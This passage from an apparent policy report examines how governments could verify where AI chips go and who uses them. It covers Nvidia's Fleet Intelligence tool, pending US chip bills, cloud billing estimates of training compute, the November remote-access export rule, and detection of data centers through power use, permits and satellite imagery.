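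Nvidia has since made the tool compulsory for some cloud companies. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported in November 2026 that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. In a statement on November 30, Nvidia extended the requirement to "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They will use the tool in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia also said it would continue to check chips at customers' sites after delivery.

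According to the statement, Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, about 1.4 percent of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. Nvidia has sold millions more since, so the share is probably below 1 percent now. If the balance for AI chips counted only these GPUs as located, about 96 percent of the total would be unaccounted for, even if each of these GPUs were as powerful as a B200.

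Nvidia Fleet Intelligence will cover more chips as neoclouds join, but it provides weaker evidence about older ones. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but provides cryptographic proof of a chip's identity and configuration only for the last two. For H100s and other Hopper chips, an auditor has to rely more on software on a server that the customer controls. Infobae points out that Nvidia has not said when neoclouds must start using the tool, which chip generations the requirement covers or what happens to companies that refuse.

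The rule also doesn't apply to universities, ordinary companies or resellers. A shell company that ships servers straight to China never installs the software, and unless it is a neocloud, nobody expects it to. Tracking would detect the diversion only if Nvidia or the server builder registered each chip before delivery and treated a chip that never appeared as missing.

### The Chip Security Act

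Congress is considering a much broader requirement in the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require a location check or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* quotes the bill as calling for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law, so the timing method is only one option. The Standard reports that chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

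By November, the Senate had included the measure in its version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on December 3 to keep it in the final text. The defense bill still had to pass, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

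The agreement came shortly before the Senate Banking Committee's *Protecting America's AI Advantage* hearing, where Huang was the only witness. Two days earlier, House members had questioned him in private for more than eleven hours. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes his answer to Scott: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. A year before, he had seemed to deny that smuggling happens. His admission settled that question but did not add to the estimates of how much smuggling there is.

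Another bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, relies on informants instead of technology. The Senate passed it in May 2026, when the House had not yet voted on it. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the bill would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines resulting from their information. The bill's sponsor cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks that each made deals worth more than $100 million. Unlike a timing check, an employee who packs or forwards the servers can reveal a false delivery address before the chips are switched on.

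### Cost, security and foreign trust

Cost is the weakest objection to location checks. IAPS estimates that a system with a few dozen landmark servers would be enough, and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It tentatively estimates that each server costs $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those rates, forty servers would cost between $300,000 and $900,000 over three years, or less than a dollar per chip if they covered a million chips. Investigations would cost much more, because somebody has to follow up on thousands of chips that don't respond and visit sites abroad.

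According to Eastland, Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had also argued that tracking was untested and might be infeasible. That argument is harder to maintain now that Nvidia requires its customers to use a tracking tool. The companies' doubts are still reasonable for hostile owners, because a program that works on a cooperative customer's server may fail against someone trying to defeat it.

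Security is a more serious concern. Any new function that answers outside messages gives attackers something to probe, and a list of where the world's AI chips are would be valuable to spies. The risk depends on what the function can do. A timing check only needs to receive a number, sign it and send it back. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including power use, memory traffic and how busy each GPU is, which could reveal much about a customer's work. Jacobs reports that customers can inspect its source code and that it can only monitor chips, not disable them. This reduces the risk of sabotage, but it means that Nvidia could detect a smuggled chip running and be unable to stop it.

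In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed tracking features, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in its H20 chips, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to enter or control a device. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and its security chief argued that building them in would create weaknesses that criminals could exploit. The following month, Reuters reported that American officials had hidden trackers in some server shipments they thought likely to be diverted. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* quotes Nvidia as saying, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products."

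A tracker in the packaging is different from a function in the chip, and an openly documented location check is not a backdoor. But a foreign buyer can't easily verify what else the firmware does, and an American law that requires one function could later require others. Buyers who worry about this might choose Chinese chips instead. IAPS counters that reliable location checks could help trade by letting the United States sell to companies in countries that it might otherwise restrict as a whole. This argument should appeal most to buyers in Southeast Asia and the Gulf, who risk losing all access to American chips. It matters little for China, where Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue.

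A treaty between the United States and China would need a system that both governments trusted. China is unlikely to accept replies signed with keys that an American company put into the chips, and the United States would have the same objection to keys from Huawei. The two governments could test each other's firmware or build a verification device together, but either would take years. Physical inspection has the advantage of leaving nothing running on the owner's machines.

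## Finding out who uses the chips and for what

A regulator can't learn who is using a chip by checking its location, because anyone with a network connection can rent one in another country. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100s and H100s through Amazon's cloud service, and every one of those chips could have been where Amazon said it was. According to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology, this use came to light only because Reuters journalists read through Chinese procurement documents.

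Export controls helped create this rental trade. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a commentary on US trade law, describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips in the early 2020s. Chinese companies could no longer buy the chips, but renting them appeared to be legal. Smugglers probably took some of the imports on to China, but customers had little reason to risk buying smuggled chips when they could rent.

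### What a cloud provider sees

A cloud provider has to know a good deal about its customers' activity to bill them and keep its machines running. *Governing Through the Cloud*, which proposes that providers help enforce AI rules, argues that this information is enough for a provider to estimate the type of a job and the amount of computation in it without reading the customer's code or data.

| Record | What a regulator could learn | What remains unknown |
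|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | Who signed the contract and who pays | Whether the customer is acting for someone else |
| Chips reserved, and for how long | The most computation the customer could have done | How much the customer actually did |
| Links between the chips | Whether the chips could work on one large job | Whether they did |
| Power drawn | How busy the chips were | What they were calculating |
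| Network traffic | How much data the chips exchanged, and with whom | What the data contained |

Training and inference usually leave different traces in these records. During training, all the chips in a cluster run at high power for weeks, exchange updates to the model at regular intervals, and send little to the outside world. A service that answers users' questions is busier by day than by night and constantly receives and sends small messages.

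Software can recognise these patterns. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester reports that classifiers identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. The classifiers were trained on data such as records from an MIT supercomputer and used measurements of power use, network traffic, memory traffic and the activity of the chips' arithmetic circuits.

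Even with that accuracy, many of the software's alarms would be false if training runs are rare. Suppose a provider hosts 10,000 jobs a month, of which 500 are training, and the software classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. It would correctly flag 475 training jobs and wrongly flag 475 others, so half of its alarms would be false. False alarms matter little for the largest runs, because few customers rent thousands of chips for weeks, and the provider can ask them what they are doing and use the software to check their answers.

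Software that distinguishes training from inference is a weaker check on customers who lie, since Ansari found no systematic test of such software against deliberate disguise. Training and inference are also becoming harder to tell apart, because much of the computing that teaches a model to reason looks like inference.

### Estimating the size of a run

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days, which would cost almost $29 million at $2 per chip-hour. The provider knows the number of chips and the hours from its own invoice. If it assumes that the customer used 16-bit numbers and reached 40 percent of the chips' top speed, the estimate is:

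10,000 chips × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 5.18 million seconds × 40% = 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the two assumptions and from the possibility that the customer spent part of the time on something else.

| Change in the assumptions | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| The chips reach 30% of top speed | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| The chips reach 50% of top speed | 2.6 × 10^25 |
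| The chips reach 30%, and a fifth of the time goes to tests and restarts | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| The customer uses 8-bit numbers and reaches 35% of the higher top speed | 3.6 × 10^25 |

The highest estimate is three times the lowest, far outside the 30 percent margin that the European Commission allows developers. But all five estimates exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the provider could report the run with some confidence. With 5,000 chips, the estimates would range from 0.6 to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes the threshold, so the provider would have to ask the customer.

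Billing records are more reliable for ruling out a very large run. Even running nonstop at full 8-bit speed, the 10,000 chips could do only about 10^26 FLOP in 60 days. In practice they would do much less, so a regulator looking for runs above that level could ignore this customer.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommended that the US government require providers of AI compute to check their customers' identities, as banks must. Ansari describes another part of the proposal, in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a regulatory threshold. On the assumptions above, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. If a warning were set at one tenth of that, a customer using 1,000 H100s would trigger it after 29 days, most of a year before reaching the threshold.

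### When one provider sees only part of a run

These estimates assume that a single provider hosts the whole job, but a developer can split a training run among several providers so that each sees only a small part. Ansari cites an example from researchers at RAND, who used game theory to study the detection of training runs. BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which could in theory be split into 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP. Providers that reported only larger jobs would miss all of them.

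The example shows how a threshold can fail, but dividing a training run makes it less efficient, because the parts still have to exchange results over long-distance links. The same inefficiency limits training over the internet. It would be less of an obstacle for a model of BLOOM's size than for one at the frontier.

Power readings might not reveal such a run either. Training BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is roughly what 120 H100s draw. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings alone would produce false alarms.

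RAND recommends combining measurements of compute with customer checks, because a customer's identity does not depend on the size of the job. If the customers for all 58 jobs had the same parent company, a regulator that received ownership details and chip-hours from every provider could add up that company's total. No provider could do this alone, and competitors are unlikely to show each other their customer lists. The scheme therefore needs a central office, and providers would have to report jobs well below the size that worries the regulator.

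### Counters on the chip

A counter inside each chip could measure what share of its top speed the chip actually runs at, which otherwise has to be assumed. The H100's existing counters are meant for debugging, and owners can access them through the firmware. Ansari therefore considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner, though useful for domestic regulation with cooperative cloud providers.

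One proposed design would spread about 10,000 small security circuits across a chip. Each would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip runs, and the chip would stop working unless a regulator renewed the allowances. At 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would take up 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or half a percent. Ansari doubts that this leaves enough room for defences against physical attack.

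Another design would put a separate processor in a sealed case with the AI chip to monitor every instruction and data transfer. It could count operations across a cluster without counting any twice. However, all the chip's data would have to pass through this processor, and nobody has published an estimate of how much that would slow the chip down.

No working prototype of a tamper-resistant counter exists. Based on the development times cited earlier, such counters would become widespread only between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, even if chipmakers started now.

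Even a perfect counter would only give the number of operations. To show what they were for, a developer could save copies of the model's weights at intervals during training and record the data used between them. An inspector would then repeat a randomly chosen stretch of training and check that it led to the next saved copy. Commercial secrecy makes it hard to give an inspector this access, so one proposal is to repeat the training on a neutral cluster that both sides agree on. The methods are still immature, and a developer could not use them to show what its other chips were doing.

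Some chips can also run work in a protected area that not even their owner can read, and issue a signed statement about that work. In principle, a developer could use this to prove that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model. According to Ansari, the versions available in April 2026 did not support jobs spread over several GPUs, which rules out every large training run. Nvidia had suggested that a later generation would support them.

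Ansari rates 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verifying claims and seven for enforcement. Ansari based the ratings on published work rather than new tests, and where sources disagreed, chose the more cautious one. The table lists the mechanisms most relevant to finding out who uses chips and for what.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records; recognising training at cooperative providers; power readings; inspections; cutting off a customer |
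| Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer identity checks; recognising training that someone has disguised; signed statements from existing commercial chips |
| Needs years of research and development | Tamper-resistant operation counters; proof of how a model was trained; protected computing for large jobs; off-switches in the chip |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several parties approve them; limits on cluster size in the chip itself |

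Banks have long experience with customer checks, but the checks rank below billing records because a customer refused by one provider can go to another. A government could supervise cloud companies on its own territory using the methods in the first two rows. Rival states that wanted to verify a treaty would also need much of what is in the third row, and until it exists they would have to rely heavily on inspections.

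### The US rule on remote access

US export controls long applied to shipped goods but not to computing sold as a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security that providing computational capacity was not subject to its rules, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The bureau came closer to regulating rented computing in May 2025, when it warned suppliers to treat the training of AI models for Chinese companies as a possible sign of prohibited military uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

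The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on November 16 and in force since November 19, goes much further. It sets a licence threshold of about 750 H100s for overseas data centers that serve companies from China and other restricted countries. At 40 percent of top speed, 750 H100s can do about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, so a Chinese company renting just under the limit would need more than a year to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

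The rule makes exporters responsible for finding out who the data center's customers are. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters must obtain information about the data center's customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the bureau will presume that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. The duty extends to customers' customers, so it covers a Singaporean firm that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

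A data center that starts serving restricted companies above the limit after the chips are delivered needs its own licence, even if it had no part in importing them. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt if the exporter reports it.

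The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt, but their suppliers must file monthly reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), these reports include the product, its performance, the quantity, the destination and the end users. Together, the reports and licence applications are the start of a chip registry for these five countries, though it records models and quantities rather than individual chips.

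The rule has limits as a monitoring tool. It relies on paperwork about customers and doesn't require anyone to measure what they run. It adds up what restricted companies use at one data center or a linked group, so it doesn't detect a company that rents from several unconnected providers. It covers exports to overseas data centers, so it appears not to apply to a Chinese customer who rents chips inside the United States.

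The ban's legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new powers to control remote access. The bureau now says that part of the ban dates from 2023, when it began to require licences for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. It reads those words as having always covered chips in other countries if a Chinese company used more than half of a data center's computing power, and it has told violators to report themselves. This reading is hard to reconcile with the bureau's earlier guidance, and companies that relied on that guidance have reason to contest it.

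*US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department license remote access to chips where the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The act has not become law, and it was not among the three chip bills that Senator Scott cleared for the defense package in early December. One of those three, the AI Overwatch Act, contains provisions on Chinese access to US chips through overseas data centers. The Korea Times reports that the White House added these provisions.

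### Duties to report training runs

No federal law requires American developers or cloud providers to report a large training run. Executive Order 14110 required developers to do so until it was revoked. The order also told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but did not finalize it. In June 2026, CNAS (2026), the think tank that estimated smuggling into China, wrote that cloud providers were still not required to verify their customers or share that information with the government. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety information and report serious incidents, but not to announce a training run.

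The EU comes closest to a reporting duty. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. Cloud providers have no such duty, so nobody independent has to confirm the developer's figure. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments and registration for many public services, but they set no compute threshold and would not cover a model that a company trained and kept for internal use.

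### Confidentiality and jurisdiction

Records of chip use are sensitive even if they contain none of the customer's data. A competitor who learned that a company had booked 10,000 H100s for 60 days could estimate the size and release date of the company's next model. The cloud provider already has this information, so the added risk comes from sending it to a government and storing it in one place. A regulator can reduce the risk by collecting only totals and ownership details, and only for customers above a certain size. But lowering that threshold to find training runs that have been split up would include more ordinary businesses.

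The US Constitution may also limit what providers can do for the government. *Compute Monitoring*, a legal analysis, raises the possibility that courts would treat a provider as a government agent if it monitored customers' data without a purpose of its own, in which case the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches would apply. Billing records are the safest basis for a reporting duty, because providers need them anyway and US courts have often given less protection to information people give to companies. Inspecting the contents of a job would be much harder to defend, and many providers use encryption so that they can't see the contents.

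Customers can avoid one country's rules by moving to providers in another. The November rule addresses this by attaching conditions to the chips, which works as long as foreign data centers want American hardware. But a US agency is then asking who a Malaysian company's customers are, which foreign governments may see as an intrusion. Those governments could collect the information themselves instead. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister has announced that data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

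Nvidia lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Nvidia has a commercial interest, but there is a more disinterested version of this argument. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* points out that a provider can measure how much compute each customer uses and can restrict or end access at any time. Nobody can do that with a chip smuggled into China or made there by Huawei. A ban on renting could therefore push Chinese developers towards hardware that outsiders know less about. But cutting off a customer does not undo a finished training run, so the argument holds only if providers check their customers and act before the run is over.

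Provider records don't help when the user owns the chips. Google trains its models on its own TPUs, and a government project would probably use its own data center. At such sites, a regulator has to rely on declarations, inspections or, eventually, counters in the chips. It can't ask for any of these until it knows the site exists.

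## Finding data centers through power, buildings and imagery

An AI data center needs a steady supply of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat that the site has to release. Even if the owner refuses to declare the site, outsiders can look for its building, cooling equipment, and power lines or generators.

### From chips to megawatts

The power a cluster needs can be worked out from the number of chips:

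facility power = number of chips × server power per chip × allowance for other computing equipment × allowance for cooling and losses

Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, which gives about 1.45 kilowatts of "IT power" per chip. It normally adds another 20 percent for cooling and electrical losses at sites of the largest cloud companies, and 40 percent elsewhere. By this method, 100,000 H100s need 145 megawatts of IT power and a facility that can supply 175 to 200 megawatts in total.

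Epoch AI's *Data centers*, the front page of its map of large AI sites, puts average consumption at only 60 to 80 percent of capacity, or roughly 105 to 165 megawatts for these chips. A common rule of thumb, 1.4 kilowatts per H100 or 140 megawatts for 100,000, is a fair estimate of average use but too low as an estimate of the grid connection's size.

Newer chips use more power each but less for the same amount of computing. Nvidia's B300 needs about 2.2 kilowatts of IT power and counts as 2.5 H100s of computing capacity. The table below shows power divided by computing capacity at four sites from *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI's log of changes to the map, with the H100 for comparison.

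| Chips | Site | IT power for 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v7 | Anthropic Lake Mariner | 72 MW |
| Nvidia B300 | Meta Aiken | 88 MW |
| Amazon Trainium | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 127 MW |
| Nvidia H100 | None; calculated above | 145 MW |
| Huawei, mostly Ascend 910C | Huawei Horinger | 210 MW |

These ratios are partly Epoch AI's own assumptions, because at most sites it estimates the power first and then infers which chips the owner probably installed. They still show that power alone isn't enough to estimate a site's computing capacity. A site with 150 megawatts of IT power could hold about 210,000 H100-equivalents if filled with Google's newest chips, but about 70,000 if filled with Huawei's. Chinese sites that use domestic chips therefore need more power than American sites with the same computing capacity, which makes them easier to find.

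### How large a site must be to stand out

Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of different sizes with the ordinary buildings around them. They assume about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, which is roughly right for B300s but too low for actual H100s.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a building of about 2,000 square metres | Few buildings of that size |
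| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or the ground | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Countless commercial sites |

The largest of these sites stands out because it has more cooling equipment than a building its size usually needs. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. But the evidence that satellites can reliably find such sites is limited, and comes from a test of image-recognition software by the researcher Joshua Clymer. The software recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold depends on this one analysis. Recognising a data center in a picture is also much easier than searching a whole country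 for one.

Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centers draw nearly the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But aluminium smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. Estimates of the number of data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide range from 335 to 1,325, which is probably an undercount. A regulator with every utility's records could list the customers above 10 megawatts and investigate them one by one, but at 0.1 megawatts it would have millions to check in the United States alone.

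A data center of a given visible size can also do more computing each year. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. If training methods also improve threefold a year, the power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 4.8 each year. Training that needs a 140-megawatt cluster today would need about 6 megawatts in two years and just over 1 megawatt in three years.

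### What satellite images show

To tell an AI data center from a warehouse or factory, Epoch AI looks for the combination of cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. In China the substation is often indoors, but the cables leading out of it are still visible.

Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, in which each pixel covers ten metres, are good enough to show land clearing and new buildings. Analysts need commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less to count the fans on a cooling unit. From the number and size of the fans, Epoch AI estimates how much heat the equipment can remove, and from that how much power the computers can use:

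IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ allowance for heat from other equipment

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The flow of cooling water listed in a permit converts to almost exactly the same figure.

The model is usually less accurate than this. Epoch AI says its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the same data, so errors at new sites may be larger.

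Satellite images are much better for following a known site than for discovering an unknown one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* calls them poorly suited to identifying data centers from scratch. In its case study of a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, nobody could have recognised a future data center from the images taken in May 2024, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. They showed only two fenced yards and some white storage units.

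Once analysts knew the location, they could use the images to check the company's claims. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was still nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also moved its completion date from 2025 to December 2026. Khazna had an interest in appearing ahead of schedule, whereas the owner of a secret site would want to hide its progress and would not announce the location.

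Images can also show whether a building is in use. For *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI's profile of a site in Inner Mongolia, analysts looked for water vapour above the cooling towers, parked cars, and coloured smears on the fans. A satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning blade appears in a different place in each colour. Land clearing at Horinger began in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. By August 2026 the site had about 81,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 7 percent of the total at the largest American site. Horinger is evidence that outsiders can measure a Chinese site, but it doesn't show that they can find a hidden one, because an official ceremony had marked the start of construction.

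### Heat, paperwork and equipment orders

A thermal camera detects heat instead of reflected sunlight, so it could show which buildings are running. This matters most for sites whose construction nobody noticed. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a thermal satellite that can distinguish objects 3.5 metres apart. The Federation of American Scientists expects this resolution to show useful detail at data centers, but leaves testing to future research. Thermal images would also show steelworks and bakeries, so heat alone would not identify a data center. Cooling towers also release much of their heat as water vapour, which makes surfaces cooler than expected from the site's power use.

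Aerial photography has already worked at close range. In 2024 the AI company xAI was seeking permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Photographs from a dedicated flight in the spring of 2025 showed 35. Thermal images published that April by the Southern Environmental Law Center indicated that 33 were running. After public complaints, xAI removed the extra turbines. Aircraft can do this only where the government allows them to fly, so the method is least useful for monitoring a state that wants to hide its data centers.

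Written records often give more detail than images. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists the number of generators and the power of each. It may also include the owner's name and the building plans. Generator capacity used to be a good guide to a site's size, but at some of the largest AI data centers, backup capacity is now far below the power the site uses. Many countries don't publish permits.

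A grid connection request can reveal a site before anyone clears the land. In Memphis, the public utility published satellite images marked with the locations of Colossus's substations and said how much power each would supply. However, developers often request power from several utilities for the same project and build it only once. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* describes an announced data center as a claim on power rather than electricity consumption. Adding up requests therefore overstates what companies will build, but the requests are still useful for finding places to watch.

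Monitors could also look for data centers through suppliers' public statements and private records, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests, because data centers need many specialised components besides chips. Large transformers and gas turbines are the most promising components to track, since few companies make them and buyers often wait years for delivery. But factories, hospitals and power companies buy them too. China also makes its own, so an outside monitor would see few of the orders for a secret Chinese site.

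A data center that generates its own power can still be detected, because gas turbines need a pipeline and have visible exhaust stacks. Few governments have reactors like those on some aircraft carriers, but Scher and Thiergart point out that these produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a government could probably generate a substantial amount in secret.

### Epoch AI's map

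Epoch AI's data center project is the largest public test of these methods. It began in November 2025 with just over a dozen sites. In September 2026 it covered 86 sites holding 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A later version covers 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of total capacity, well above New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimated its coverage on December 3, 2026, at 46 percent, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent.

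That figure is not a success rate, because Epoch AI prioritizes large sites, includes few that opened before 2024, and covers the United States far better than other countries. It also isn't searching for sites that anyone has seriously tried to hide. Most of its discoveries start with a news story, a company announcement or another database. For example, after The New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, analysts searched images of the county for buildings like one they knew in Indiana. They found some sites by accident, such as the Amazon and Microsoft sites they noticed while looking for a Meta site in Ohio.

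The errors that Epoch AI has corrected mostly concern what is inside a building or when it opened, rather than whether it exists:

| Site | Original estimate | Correction | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | 1.5 gigawatts | Rejected as unrealistic for the building | Analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 600 MW running by April 1, 2026 | 200 MW on April 22 | A post by Oracle, the chips' owner |
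| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 1.2 million H100-equivalents when complete | 1.0 million | An industry expert said that some of the buildings were not for AI |
| Huawei Wuhu, China | 97,000 H100-equivalents | 53,000 | A new estimate of which chips it holds |

The Wuhu correction nearly halved the estimate of the site's computing capacity but changed the power estimate by only 1 percent. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz had warned in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips or the power they use. Epoch AI has since shown that outsiders can estimate power reasonably well, but images still reveal little about the chips. The Abilene and Prometheus entries, described in Epoch AI's *Changelog*, show that the map also depends heavily on people with inside knowledge, and nobody would post a correction about a secret site.

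### What governments make operators report

Governments can require operators to report figures that outside analysts have to estimate. Under EU energy law, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power must report their energy use, water use and other figures to a European database every year. That threshold, enough power for about 345 H100s, is one-twentieth of the size at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

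The EU database has gaps that limit its use for monitoring AI. Operators don't have to report how many AI chips they have, and the public sees only totals, not figures for individual sites. Data centers that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. Many operators did not file the first reports, which were due in September 2024. A missing report could mean that an operator ignored the rule or that no such data center exists, so officials need an independent list of sites to check against.

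In the United States, the EIA regularly surveys a sample of commercial building owners about energy use, which yields national averages rather than a list of data centers. In early 2024, it tried to require cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use under an emergency procedure. A mining company and an industry group sued, and within weeks the agency withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. A mandatory survey of AI data centers could face the same opposition if the government rushed it.

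China publishes a national total for its computing capacity, which *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports as 788 exaflops (788 billion billion operations per second) at 16-bit precision in June 2025. That is equivalent to about 800,000 H100s, based on the H100's 16-bit speed. The market research firm IDC expected the total to reach 1,037 exaflops by the end of the year, or about 1.05 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million by then, almost twice IDC's forecast.

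Smuggled chips could explain much of the difference, since their owners have reason not to declare them. Without Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, its total for China falls to about 1.3 million. The rest of the gap could come from uncertainty in either estimate or from private data centers missing from the official count. A foreign government could use China's official total as a rough minimum, but could not check it without a list of sites.

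### The chances of finding a secret site

Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but that no one could rule one out with full confidence. They give no probability because it depends on what intelligence agencies can detect by combining satellites, intercepted communications and informants. Using ownership records, they suggest that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for, which would roughly limit the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is too high to reassure a treaty's members, because it is ten times the size of the cluster that would worry them.

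Some published judgements sound more optimistic because they address an easier problem than finding data centers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that verifying rules on AI in data centers could be possible within a few years, given serious effort. One scheme it describes requires special hardware to be installed in data centers, so it works only at sites that inspectors already know about.

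How fast a site would be found matters as much as whether it would be found at all. According to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), the large sites on Epoch AI's map take between just over one year and about 3.6 years from construction to operation. Suppose that the chance of discovering a secret site is 30 percent in each year of construction. The chance of finding it before it opens is then:

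1 − 0.7^(years of construction)

This gives about 32 percent for a site that takes 1.1 years to build and 72 percent for one that takes 3.6 years. Nobody knows the real yearly chance, but the example shows how much building quickly lowers the chance of being found.

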